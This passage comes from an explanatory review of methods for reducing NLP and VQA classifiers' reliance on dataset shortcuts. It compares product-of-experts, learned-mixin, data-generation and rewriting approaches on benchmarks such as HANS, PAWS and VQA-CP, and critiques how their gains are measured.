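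On film reviews, the pipeline found patterns strongly associated with positive or negative sentiment, but the classifier exploited none of the 13 that the pipeline could test. *UNMASK* takes this as the correct result, because words that signal sentiment are part of the task. The test's design probably also contributes, because each edit has to preserve the review's sentiment. An edit therefore presumably replaces one favourable word with another, which should not change a competent classifier's prediction.

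Once the patterns are named, the earlier methods can be used. One experiment combined a product of experts, whose bias-only model was built from the confirmed patterns, with weights that balance the groups. This raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%. The 12.6-point gain is larger than any in the table above, but the final score is lower than most of the scores there because the baseline in these experiments was so low. RoBERTa gained 4.1 points from a baseline of 74.5%.

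The result is stronger on toxic comments, where the patterns recovered six of the eight identity groups whose mention is a shortcut for toxicity, missing only "male" and "female". Retraining BERT's final layer on groups defined by the patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with a published 70.1% for the same technique with hand-labelled groups. A simpler search for words associated with a label, followed by the same statistical tests, reached 68.2%.

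It is less certain whether the pipeline can find a shortcut that nobody has described. Researchers had published MNLI's overlap and negation cues years before, and the training data of the language model that proposed the patterns may well have included descriptions of them. The pipeline also can't find shortcuts that can't be expressed in a line of code, such as a topic or a writing style. A weak model isn't limited in this way, but it doesn't show the researcher which shortcuts it has learned.

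## How large are the gains on out-of-domain tests, and what do they measure?

Two papers give the fullest comparisons of methods that target a known shortcut. In *Mind the Trade-off* (2020), Utama and colleagues trained BERT five times with each method and reported the spread between runs. Clark and colleagues (2019) tested methods on visual question answering and reading comprehension but did not report the spread.

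Their reading-comprehension test is Adversarial SQuAD. In the original SQuAD dataset, the answer to each question is a stretch of the passage. The adversarial version adds to the passage a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. The shortcut is to pick the sentence that shares the most words with the question. The score, F1, measures the word overlap between the predicted and correct answers.

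In the table, the HANS and FEVER-Symmetric rows come from *Mind the Trade-off*, and the other rows come from Clark and colleagues. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Out-of-domain test | Training method | In-distribution score | Out-of-domain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | Ordinary | 84.6 | 61.1 ± 1.1 |
| HANS | Product of experts | 83.0 | 69.2 ± 2.6 |
| HANS | Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | little changed | 64.9 ± 2.4 |
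| HANS | Confidence regularisation | 84.7 | 69.1 ± 1.2 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, versions 1 and 2 | Ordinary | 85.8 ± 0.1 | 57.9 ± 1.1 and 64.4 ± 0.6 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, versions 1 and 2 | Weights from phrase counts | 85.5 ± 0.3 | 61.7 ± 1.1 and 66.5 ± 1.3 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, versions 1 and 2 | Product of experts | 83.3 ± 0.3 | 61.7 ± 1.5 and 65.5 ± 0.7 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, versions 1 and 2 | Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 83.1 ± 0.7 | 60.4 ± 2.4 and 64.9 ± 1.6 |
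| FEVER-Symmetric, versions 1 and 2 | Confidence regularisation | 86.4 ± 0.2 | 60.5 ± 0.4 and 66.2 ± 0.6 |
| VQA-CP v2 | Ordinary | not reported | 39.2 |
| VQA-CP v2 | Weight 1 − *b*(*y*) | not reported | 40.1 |
| VQA-CP v2 | Product of experts | not reported | 39.9 |
| VQA-CP v2 | Learned-mixin | not reported | 48.7 |
| VQA-CP v2 | Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | not reported | 52.1 |
| Adversarial SQuAD (F1) | Ordinary | 80.6 | 42.5 |
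| Adversarial SQuAD (F1) | Weight 1 − *b*(*y*) | 80.6 | 41.6 |
| Adversarial SQuAD (F1) | Product of experts | 78.6 | 47.2 |
| Adversarial SQuAD (F1) | Learned-mixin | 80.4 | 42.3 |
| Adversarial SQuAD (F1) | Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 75.9 | 51.8 |

The largest gains are 12.9 points on VQA-CP, 9.3 on Adversarial SQuAD and 8.1 on HANS. No method gains more than 3.8 points on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric or 2.1 on the second. The simplest method, phrase-count weighting, scores best on FEVER-Symmetric and barely lowers scores on ordinary data.

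Several differences are no larger than the spread between runs. The learned-mixin gains 0.5 points on the second version of FEVER-Symmetric, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Its 2.5-point gain on the first version is about equal to the standard deviation. Product of experts and confidence regularisation are indistinguishable on HANS. No spread is available for VQA-CP, but plain product of experts and reweighting each gain less than one point there, which is too small to matter much.

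The standard deviations also leave out the uncertainty from a small test set. The original FEVER-Symmetric has fewer than a thousand pairs, so a score near 60% has a sampling error of about 1.6 points even if every run gives identical answers.

### A hundred runs of the same model

Measuring performance on HANS requires several training runs because scores vary widely between runs even with ordinary training. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MNLI development data, and pairs of models agreed on an average of 93.1% of the labels.

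On HANS, the same models differed greatly in one category, non-entailed hypotheses that reuse the premise's words in a different order, where accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. For pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66%.

This category is one of six equal parts of HANS, so moving from the worst run to the best would raise the total score by 8.3 points, as much as product of experts gained. A comparison of one ordinary run with one debiased run could therefore show an 8-point gain from a method that does nothing, though only with extreme luck. The standard deviation in the category was 12 points, which corresponds to about 2 points on the total score for a single run and about 0.9 for an average of five.

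The runs seem to fall into distinct groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up in which Juneja and colleagues found that the models that did well in this category and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss. A basin is a region of weights where training loss stays low, and moving between basins means passing through weights with a higher loss. An average over a few runs may then mostly reflect how many landed in the better basin.

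The HANS gains in *Mind the Trade-off* are still hard to attribute to chance, because they come mostly from the two categories where accuracy varies little between models. Confidence regularisation raised accuracy from 52.7% to 66.5% where the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and from 57.9% to 67.2% where it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. In the word-overlap category, where accuracy varies widely, it rose only from 72.4% to 73.3%. Across the 100 ordinary models, accuracy on the non-entailed examples in the two stable categories had standard deviations of 2 and 4 points.

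Debiased models' results vary more between training runs than those of ordinary models. Clark and colleagues noticed high variance with BERT on HANS and suspected that ensembles make it worse. The most extreme case is Sanh and colleagues' method that combines the product-of-experts loss with the ordinary loss and does not target a named shortcut. Over six runs, its accuracy on non-entailed word-overlap examples averaged 66.0% with a standard deviation of 20.2 points, while its accuracy on mismatched MNLI varied by only 0.3 points. When Mendelson and Belinkov reimplemented the methods in one codebase, product of experts and debiased focal loss failed to converge with a weak model trained on a subset of the data.

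Results for the same method also differ between papers. With handcrafted overlap features and BERT, product of experts gained 4.4 points on HANS for Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, 5.5 for Clark and colleagues and 8.1 in *Mind the Trade-off*. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, the plain weight 1 − *b*(*y*) did better than product of experts, reaching 69.2% compared with 67.9%. With a recurrent network instead of BERT, no method raised the score from 50.6% to more than 53.7%, while a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%.

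### Settings chosen on the test itself

The two largest gains in the table, on VQA-CP and Adversarial SQuAD, come from the learned-mixin with an entropy penalty. Clark and colleagues chose the strength of that penalty based on test-set scores. The penalty accounts for 3.4 of the 12.9 points gained on VQA-CP and for the entire gain on Adversarial SQuAD, where the learned-mixin without it scored slightly below ordinary training.

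In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues tested the method with less tuning. They had no development sets to tune on, so they used Clark and colleagues' default strengths. The default for MNLI was 0.03, which Clark and colleagues had selected on HANS. The method gained 3.8 points on HANS, less than half the product's gain. On FEVER, it lost 2.7 points in-distribution and gained 0.5 to 2.5 points out-of-distribution.

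Knowledge of a test can also influence the design of the bias-only model. For the Adversarial SQuAD scores in the table, Clark and colleagues used one that ignores pronouns and numbers when it compares sentences with the question, because the added sentences never contain pronouns or numbers from the question. With a bias-only model that uses all words, the best score falls from 51.8 to 48.3 and the product's score from 47.2 to 44.4. So a researcher who knew about the shortcut but not how the test was built, and who could not tune a penalty, would have gained about 2 points instead of 9.

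Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues note that tuning is difficult when no out-of-domain data is available, and that HANS has no development set. To compare fairly with Clark and colleagues, they still tuned the focal loss's exponent, trying five values and selecting *γ* = 3. Their product of experts has no such exponent, so it is the cleaner comparison. It gained 4.4 points, against 7.4 for the focal loss.

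### Why accuracy falls on ordinary data

Some loss on the ordinary test is unavoidable, because the shortcut works there. Clark and colleagues planted a token at the start of the hypothesis that matched the label 80% of the time. An ordinary model scored 86.5% on data with the same token, while a model trained with random tokens, which did not help predict the label, scored 78.9%. The planted token therefore added 7.6 points, which any model that ignores it loses.

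The debiased models that relied less on the token lost more accuracy on the ordinary test, where the token was informative. With the entropy penalty, the learned-mixin scored 77.7% on that test and 76.8% when the token was random. It had almost stopped using the token, but it scored one or two points below a model trained without a shortcut, so it had learnt the task slightly less well. Product of experts scored 81.3% and 76.3%, keeping more accuracy on the ordinary test because it still relied partly on the token.

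Debiased models learn less well because the examples that the bias-only model solves produce small gradients, which Utama and colleagues describe as effectively reducing the amount of training data. They examined a product-of-experts model trained not to rely on word overlap and found that most of its drop in accuracy on MNLI came from such examples.

Adding the bias-only model back at test time returned MNLI accuracy to the level of ordinary BERT, but performance on HANS became poor again. Training the two models as a product had divided the task between them, and the main model had not learned another way to solve the examples that the bias-only model handled.

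The MNLI-hard results show the same division for cues in the hypothesis. Utama and colleagues' product of experts, trained against a hypothesis-only model, raised accuracy on the matched hard set from 76.8% to 79.8% but lowered accuracy on the whole matched test from 84.6% to 82.8%. The fastText classifier that defined the hard set got 53.9% of the matched examples right, so the accuracy on the remaining "easy" examples can be worked out:

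| Training method | All matched examples | Hard | Easy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6 | 76.8 | 91 |
| Product of experts | 82.8 | 79.8 | 85 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 79.5 | 79.2 | 80 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.1 | 78.3 | 89 |

Product of experts gained 3 points on the hard examples and lost about 6 on the easy ones. The learned-mixin did equally well on both, as expected of a model that gets no help from the hypothesis cues, but it closed the gap almost entirely by getting worse on the easy examples. Confidence regularisation kept most of the ordinary model's advantage on the easy examples and gained only 1.5 points on the hard ones. Some easy examples are presumably easy for reasons other than these cues, so the ideal gap between easy and hard examples isn't zero, and nobody knows how large it should be.

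Debiasing does not always reduce accuracy on ordinary data. Clark and colleagues removed all questions about places from the training data of TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with supporting documents, and tested on questions about places. Their bias-only model used tags that mark names of people, places and organisations. Product of experts raised the share of exactly correct answers from 41.2% to 44.4% on the questions about places and from 59.3% to 60.0% in-distribution. When they removed questions about people instead, the learned-mixin without a penalty also improved both scores, by 1.6 and 0.8 points.

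### Does the model judge PAWS pairs better?

The PAWS results show most clearly that a higher out-of-domain score does not necessarily mean better understanding. As reported above, product of experts raises BERT's accuracy on non-paraphrases from 9.8% to 49.9% but lowers its accuracy on true paraphrases from 96.9% to 71.0%.

*Mind the Trade-off* reports results separately for paraphrases and non-paraphrases, which matters here because overall accuracy depends on the mix of the two. If about 31% of the pairs are paraphrases, as in the Quora part of PAWS as a whole, overall accuracy rises from roughly 37% to 56%, which is still below the 69% a model would score by always answering "not a paraphrase." The plain average of the two class accuracies rises from 53.4% to 60.5%, compared with 50% for a model that always gives the same answer.

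Even that 7-point rise could occur without the classifier getting better at telling paraphrases from non-paraphrases. A classifier scores each pair and calls it a paraphrase if the score is above some threshold. Raising the threshold makes it reject more pairs of both kinds, which improves the average of the two accuracies if the old threshold was far too low.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to say "yes", offers a rough check. Suppose the scores of paraphrases and non-paraphrases form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

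*d*′ = *z*(accuracy on paraphrases) + *z*(accuracy on non-paraphrases)

where *z* converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion below it. Moving the threshold changes both accuracies but leaves *d*′ the same. For ordinary BERT, *z*(0.969) is 1.87 and *z*(0.098) is −1.29, so *d*′ is 0.57. For product of experts the two values are 0.55 and 0.00, which gives 0.55.

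| Training method | Paraphrases | Non-paraphrases | Average | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.9 ± 0.3 | 9.8 ± 0.4 | 53.4 | 0.57 |
| Confidence regularisation | 91.0 ± 1.8 | 19.8 ± 1.3 | 55.4 | 0.49 |
| Product of experts | 71.0 ± 2.3 | 49.9 ± 2.3 | 60.5 | 0.55 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 69.7 ± 4.3 | 51.7 ± 4.3 | 60.7 | 0.56 |

None of the methods separates the two kinds of pair better than ordinary BERT does. Raising the score that ordinary BERT needs to label a pair a paraphrase would give the same results. This analysis assumes equal bell curves, which four pairs of averages can't test, but the results give no evidence that the methods improve the model's use of word order.

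The methods still haven't failed on their own terms, since the debiased model no longer treats shared words as a sufficient reason to predict "paraphrase". Almost every PAWS pair has high word overlap, so if the main model stops counting overlap as evidence, all the pairs' scores fall by a similar amount, as if the threshold had been raised. But the model hasn't learnt what to look at instead, and the few hundred counterexamples in the Quora training data gave it little chance to.

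On ordinary Quora data, product of experts lowered accuracy on duplicate questions from 88.4% to 80.8% and raised it on non-duplicates from 92.5% to 93.5%. By the same calculation, *d*′ fell from 2.6 to 2.4, so the model got slightly worse at distinguishing the two. Utama and colleagues ask in their introduction whether debiasing captures "a better notion of language understanding" or merely biases models in other directions. For PAWS, the second seems closer to the truth.

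The same doubt applies to HANS. In Sanh and colleagues' experiments, ordinary BERT got about 99.4% of the entailed examples right and 26.7% of the others, averaged over the three kinds of sentence. Those figures correspond to a *d*′ of about 1.9. With the best possible threshold, a model with that *d*′ would score about 82%, more than any debiased BERT discussed so far. This estimate is rough, because small changes in accuracy near 100% change *z* a lot and because the halves mix several kinds of sentence. But it means that a rise from 62% to 69% on HANS is not by itself evidence that a model handles grammar better. Sanh and colleagues' plain product of experts lowered accuracy on entailed word-overlap examples from 99.5% to 71.9%, a drop similar to the one on PAWS.

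Jeon and colleagues offer some evidence that such gains don't come only from a moved threshold. Compared with Sanh and colleagues' mixed-loss model, their bias experts raised accuracy on non-entailed word-overlap examples from 66.0% to 83.7% and lost only 1.8 points on the entailed ones. Moving the threshold would normally lower accuracy on entailed examples by more. However, the comparison is with another debiased model, and the 17.7-point gain is smaller than that model's 20-point standard deviation. In the other two categories, accuracy rose by 8.4 and 5.1 points on non-entailed examples and fell by less than one point on entailed ones.

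A fairer test would be to adjust the ordinary model's threshold until its accuracy on entailed examples matched the debiased model's, then compare the two models on non-entailed examples. If the debiased model still did better, it would have learnt something beyond a shift in threshold.

### How reversed answers inflate VQA-CP scores

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that, for a given type of question, the answers that are common in VQA-CP's training set tend to be rare in its test set, and vice versa. A method can exploit this reversal without looking at any image. The reversal results from how Agrawal and colleagues split the data, and it is very unlike how answers would change in practice.

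To show this, they wrote a program that counts how often each answer follows each question type in training, then draws an answer at random with probability proportional to the inverse of its count. Suppose 90% of the training answers to one question type are "yes" and 10% are "no". The program then outputs "no" 90% of the time. If the proportions are reversed in the test set, it will be right in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases.

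Random inverted guessing scored 83.3% on yes/no questions, compared with 72.6% for the learned-mixin with an entropy penalty. On questions with a number as the answer, guessing scored 49.3% and the learned-mixin 31.1%. On all other questions, which have over a thousand possible answers, guessing got almost nothing right.

A second trick was to train an ordinary model and then block its top-ranked answer. This raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 43.0% to 82.4%, but it lowered overall accuracy on data held out from the training set from 64.7% to 30.9%.

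The breakdown by question type changes the meaning of the largest gain in the first table:

| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 38.8 |
| Learned-mixin | 72.8 | 14.6 | 45.6 | 48.8 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| Random answers, inverted | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 31.8 |

The published totals imply that about 29% of the test questions are yes/no, 15% ask for a number and 56% are of other kinds. Yes/no questions therefore contribute 8.6 points of the learned-mixin's gain of about 13, number questions 2.9 and the others 1.7. So nearly nine tenths of the gain comes from questions on which random guessing does better. The total doesn't show whether the learned-mixin gained by reversing the answers or by using the image more. Only the gain on the other questions, which is 3 points when they are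 scored separately, is hard to obtain by a trick, and it is about as large as the gains on FEVER-Symmetric.

Teney and colleagues also criticise how papers select models and measure in-distribution accuracy. Most papers, including Clark and colleagues', select their models on the test set. Inverted guessing beats a trained model on some questions, so a model may score best early in training, before it has learnt much, and choosing the best test score will select that early version. Papers also tend to measure in-distribution accuracy by retraining the model on the standard VQA v2 data. VQA v2 was designed so that each question appears with two images that have different answers, which makes its answers nearly balanced. A method that reverses answer frequencies therefore has little to reverse there and appears harmless.

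They demonstrated this with a simple regulariser that pairs questions with random images and lowers the probability of the correct answer, since the image gives no support for it. At high strength, it reached 55.4% accuracy on VQA-CP, above the learned-mixin with its penalty. When the model was retrained on VQA v2, the regulariser seemed to lower accuracy by 2.7 points, but on held-out data from VQA-CP's own training set, it lowered accuracy by 10.5 points.

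The same regulariser at a lower strength probably produced a real improvement. With training and testing restricted to "other" questions, it raised accuracy from 46.0% to 48.0% and lowered in-distribution accuracy by 2.3 points. A stronger setting scored higher on the full test but lower on these questions, so choosing the strength by the overall score would select the model that does worse on them.

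Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, reached a similar conclusion about a different family of methods. HINT and SCR train a model to be sensitive to the parts of the image that people consider relevant, using human attention maps or written explanations. Both raised VQA-CP accuracy from about 40% to between 48% and 49%. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan then repeated the training with misleading guidance:

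| Guidance during training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant regions | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random regions, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random regions, changed at every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences between these variants were not statistically significant, and the variants of each method got the same questions right and wrong about 90% of the time or more. Accuracy evidently didn't depend on which regions the model relied on. Even with the correct guidance, the region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant regions only 30% of the time for HINT and 20% for SCR.

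All the variants had lower accuracy on the training data, by 8 to 14 points. Shrestha and colleagues suspected that lower training accuracy weakens the model's learned preference for typical answers, and that this alone raises test accuracy. They tested this with a loss term that pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. When they applied it to a fixed 1% of the training examples, test accuracy was 48.9%.

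They did not study bias-only models, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it is a useful comparison. A term with no information about the shortcut or the image gained almost 9 points on VQA-CP, while the learned-mixin without its penalty gained 9.5.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, later defended the grounding methods. They point out that the image features given to these models often don't contain the relevant object, so neither training nor testing can reward a model for using the right part of the image. When they corrected this, they found the methods much more effective. This is a good reason not to dismiss grounding, but it doesn't make the earlier VQA-CP scores evidence that grounding works.

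The critics propose fairly simple changes. Teney and colleagues want researchers to hold out 8,000 training examples and test each model on both those and the out-of-domain set, without retraining. They also recommend focusing on the "other" questions, tuning baselines as carefully as new methods, repeating runs when differences are small, and checking that a regulariser's effect grows with its strength. For new benchmarks, they suggest several splits with different kinds and degrees of shift, so that methods gain little from exploiting any single reversal, and edited examples to test whether a model's answer changes when the evidence does. Shrestha and colleagues also ask researchers to report training accuracy, and call for synthetic datasets in which the relevant part of every image is known.

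### A 2026 result without an out-of-domain test

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* reports a much smaller loss of accuracy from debiasing on SNLI. It used ELECTRA-small, a pretrained model with 14 million parameters, and a weighted loss instead of a true product of experts. Accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test fell from 89.3% to 89.1%, while agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. The paper presents the lower agreement as reduced reliance on the shortcut.

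The hypothesis-only model's accuracy is suspiciously low. The abstract gives it as 57.7%, but the results table gives 45.8%. The paper also attributes 57.7% to Poliak and colleagues, who reported 69.0%. A simple fastText classifier reached 67.0% in 2018, so a pretrained network should do at least as well. If 45.8% is correct, the hypothesis-only model missed most of the cues it was supposed to capture, and weights based on its confidence would have been unreliable for identifying which examples contain a shortcut.

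Agreement is also difficult to interpret. A model that answered every SNLI question correctly would still agree with the hypothesis-only model 45.8% of the time, because that is how often the hypothesis-only model is right. The debiased model's 45.0% therefore doesn't measure how much shortcut use remains. Lower agreement isn't always better either, since a model that guessed among the three labels at random would agree only 33% of the time. The fall of nearly 5 points does suggest that the two models now share fewer errors, but it is not an out-of-domain score, and the paper reports none for HANS or any other standard test.

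Instead, it uses its own test suites, on which debiasing improves accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points. It also uses 150 SNLI examples that contain a negation and considerable word overlap. Accuracy on those 150 was 82.7% with debiasing and 78.9% without, a difference of about six examples, although no whole number of correct answers out of 150 gives 78.9%. The paper reports that an ablation identified the best weighting strength, but the figure caption describes the ablation as simulated. These results add little to the evidence from 2019 and 2020.

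## How does changing the training data compare?

Zhou and Bansal (2020) made the most direct comparison by applying both kinds of debiasing to the same network, a recurrent one that encodes each sentence separately, which is an older design than BERT. They trained it on MNLI and targeted two shortcuts, contradiction words and word overlap.

### Repeated and synthetic examples

For each shortcut, they built a balanced test of 1,100 real MNLI pairs. In the negation test, every hypothesis contains "not", "no", "any", "never" or "anything", but only half of the pairs are contradictions. In the overlap test, the two sentences in each pair share most of their words, but only half of the pairs are entailments. The other half of each test consists of counterexamples to the shortcut. They also used stress tests, which append an empty clause such as "and false is not true" to the hypothesis and keep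 the original label.

One data-level method repeated natural counterexamples from MNLI, and the other added synthetic pairs generated the same way as the stress tests. The model-based method, orthogonal projection, removes from the network's output whatever a bag-of-words model can predict. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Negation, counterexamples | Negation, all pairs | Negation stress test, counterexamples | Overlap, counterexamples | Overlap, all pairs |
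|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.7 | 70.5 | 38.7 | 59.4 | 76.3 |
| 20,000 repeated examples | 49.0 | 71.1 | 40.2 | 64.1 | 77.5 |
| 50,000 repeated examples | 47.9 | 70.6 | 42.1 | 64.7 | 76.4 |
| 50,000 synthetic examples | 47.1 | 71.2 | 68.4 | 58.6 | 75.7 |
| Orthogonal projection | 56.3 | 72.6 | 48.0 | 69.3 | 75.1 |

On counterexamples, projection gained 10.6 points for negation and 9.9 for overlap, while repeating training examples gained at most 3.3 and 5.3, respectively. Increasing the number of repeated examples from 20,000 to 50,000 added almost nothing, presumably because the network only trains on the same sentences more often.

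Training on just 500 synthetic pairs raised accuracy on the negation stress test from 38.7% to 65.8%. On real sentences with negation, even 50,000 pairs added only 1.4 points, less than the 2.3-point standard deviation between ordinary runs. The network had learnt to ignore an empty clause at the end of a sentence, as intended, but little else.

Projection's lead is smaller when both halves of each test are counted. The halves are equal in size, so accuracy on the pairs that follow the shortcut can be calculated from the table. For overlap, projection lowered this accuracy from 93.2% to 80.9%, a larger change than its gain on the counterexamples. Repeating 20,000 examples lowered it only to 90.9%, so repetition was 2.4 points more accurate than projection across all pairs. For negation, projection was still better by 1.5 points.

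Zhou and Bansal also tried the data changes on BERT. Repetition did not help with negation, as accuracy on the counterexamples went from 71.2% to between 70.2% and 70.7%. The synthetic pairs again helped only on the test they imitate, and the gain was largest when the added clause was "and true is true". BERT got 6.5% of entailed pairs right with that clause added, and 500 synthetic examples raised this to 82.4%. Zhou and Bansal did not apply projection to BERT, so the direct comparison covers only recurrent networks.

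### Generating new pairs and filtering them

A template produces thousands of examples of the same pattern. A language model can write more varied examples, but it will reproduce any shortcuts in the dataset it learns from. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) therefore combined a generator with two filters in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*.

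Researchers trained GPT-2 on an NLI dataset to generate a premise, then a label, then a hypothesis that fits both. Its hypotheses often didn't match the label, so they also trained it to assign a low probability to each real hypothesis when the label before that hypothesis was wrong. They then discarded any generated pair whose intended label was unlikely according to a RoBERTa model trained on the original dataset.

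The remaining filter removes shortcuts. It checks a list of features that should not predict the label: single words and word pairs, the length of the hypothesis, word overlap, and the prediction of a hypothesis-only BERT. If a feature occurs in *n* examples and a share *p̂* of them has a given label, then with three labels its score is

*z* = (*p̂* − 1/3) / √((1/3)(2/3)/*n*)

The score measures how far the share is from one third, in units of the variation expected by chance. If 90 of 100 hypotheses with "not" are contradictions, the score, *z*, is 12. A word that occurs in 100,000 examples scores 11 even if only 35% of them are contradictions. A weak correlation can therefore get a high score if the word is common enough.

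The filter goes through the data in batches. It rejects a pair if it contains one of the features most strongly associated with its label among the pairs accepted so far. On data generated from SNLI, it rejected about 85% of pairs, which shows how thoroughly GPT-2 had learned the shortcuts. Wu and colleagues then trained the generator further to imitate the original pairs that pass the filter and to avoid the words that cause the others to fail.

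They combined the new pairs with MNLI in several ways, each giving about 740,000 pairs, compared with 383,000 in the original. BERT's accuracy on HANS was 54.4% with ordinary MNLI. It rose to 62.6% when they kept MNLI whole and added filtered pairs, and to 67.7% when they filtered MNLI first and then added generated pairs that did not bring the shortcuts back. Filtering MNLI slightly reduced ordinary accuracy, which fell from 84.1% to 83.4% on the matched test but rose to 85.1% when they kept MNLI whole.

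The 13.3-point gain on HANS is larger than any reported above for a product of experts on BERT, but its baseline was unusually low. The final score is about the same as the 69.2% that a product of experts reached in *Mind the Trade-off*, given the standard deviation of 3.5 points for the generated data.

The gains extend beyond HANS. On a collection of seven adversarial tests for NLI, the average rose from 71.2% to 75.4%. The best of four simpler kinds of augmentation, swapping premise and hypothesis, reached 73.6%. RoBERTa, a stronger model than BERT, selects which generated pairs to keep, so the improvement may come partly from BERT learning from RoBERTa's selections and partly from the weaker shortcuts.

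### Rewriting existing pairs

Guo, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Debias NLU Datasets via Training-free Perturbations*, hide some words of an existing pair and fill the gaps with a ready-made language model, so they don't need to train a generator. They use the same *z* score, but act on every feature whose score is above 20 or below −20.

If a label is too common among examples with a feature, the method replaces examples that have both with rewritten versions that lack the feature. For instance, "He is sleeping" and "Nobody sleeps" become "He is awake" and "He sleeps", which is still a contradiction but without "nobody". If a label is too rare, the method hides and replaces words other than the feature, then adds the result as an extra example. "Everyone stays" and "Nobody leaves" become "Nobody stays" and "Nobody remains", a new entailment with "nobody".

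The threshold leaves some shortcuts in place. If a feature appears in 10,000 examples, a label can make up anywhere from about 24% to 43% of them without crossing the threshold. A feature that appears in 200 examples or fewer can't exceed the threshold even if all of them have the same label, because the highest possible score for *n* examples is √(2*n*).

On MNLI, the method increased the training data from 391,000 to 594,000 pairs and raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 63.3% to 69.0%. Two other ways of adding data did not produce the same gain. Back-translation, which paraphrases a sentence by translating it into another language and back, gave 64.7%, and a standard set of simple word edits gave 63.0%. The method also raised accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric from 58.1% to 62.5%.

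Keeping the labels correct is the difficult part. The method puts "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" between the two sentences as a hint to the language model. A BERT classifier trained on the original data then chooses the candidate that best fits the intended label. Without the classifier, HANS accuracy fell to 57.0%, well below that of ordinary training. Some errors still get through, and one of the published examples pairs "They were cleaning the pace all right" with "They are pushing the car" as an entailment.

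The checking classifier has presumably learnt MNLI's shortcuts too, so it may be more likely to accept candidates that contain some other cue for the intended label. Guo and colleagues found a hint of this when they lowered the threshold to zero and produced 740,000 pairs. HANS accuracy dropped slightly, to 68.4%, and they suspect that the extra pairs introduced unknown biases. The 2026 audit of *UNMASK*'s edits suggests that newer language models may make fewer labelling errors, though that pipeline used the edits to test classifiers, not to train them.

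### Adding a product of experts to new data

Zhou and Bansal report that combining projection with their data changes gave no further gain, but they give no figures. The two later papers found the opposite. Both trained BERT with new data, with a product of experts, and with the two together:

| Training | MNLI-hard, Wu and colleagues | MNLI-hard, Guo and colleagues | HANS, Wu and colleagues | HANS, Guo and colleagues |
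|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 | 76.2 | 54.4 | 63.3 |
| Product of experts | 77.5 | 78.2 | 63.4 | 68.8 |
| New data | 78.6 | 78.7 | 62.6 | 69.0 |
| Both | 80.0 | 79.8 | 68.8 | 72.9 |

In all four columns, the gain from using both methods is between 80% and 95% of the sum of their separate gains, so the two methods seem to correct mostly different errors. The HANS figures are less certain because HANS scores vary so much between runs, and Wu and colleagues ran their product of experts only once per dataset.

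The disagreement with Zhou and Bansal probably comes from the data they added. They repeated existing examples, which added no new sentences, and their synthetic examples all taught the model the same thing. Generated and rewritten pairs are more varied, so the main model can learn from them even when the objective gives less weight to easy examples.

New data can also reduce the accuracy loss that a product of experts causes on ordinary examples. Guo and colleagues found that a product of experts aimed at hypothesis cues lowered accuracy on the matched MNLI test from 84.7% to 82.3%, and that training it on the rewritten data raised accuracy to 83.7%.

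*Mind the Trade-off* describes a similar test with real examples. Utama and colleagues added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the Quora training data and tested on the remaining 10,000 or so. Ordinary BERT got roughly 37% right without the added pairs and 71.6% with them. Confidence regularisation, which softens the training targets of shortcut examples, raised accuracy further to 77.1%. The added data therefore accounts for about 35 points of the improvement and confidence regularisation for about 5.5.

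Even so, a model that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score about 69% if the test set has the same mix of labels as PAWS as a whole. Zhang and colleagues had raised BERT to 85% by adding more PAWS pairs to its training data.

The same experiment shows that a debiasing objective can make the side effects of new data worse. As Utama and colleagues added more PAWS pairs, ordinary BERT improved on non-paraphrases and slowly got worse on true paraphrases. Training with a product of experts made both changes larger. Accuracy reached 93% on non-paraphrases but fell sharply on true paraphrases. Most of the added pairs are non-paraphrases with high overlap, and the objective gives these pairs the most influence, so the model probably learnt to reject high-overlap pairs too readily.

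### Discarding examples until the groups are equal

All of these methods make the dataset larger, but removing examples can also balance it and takes almost no work. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared this with group DRO, which trains on whichever group of examples currently has the highest loss.

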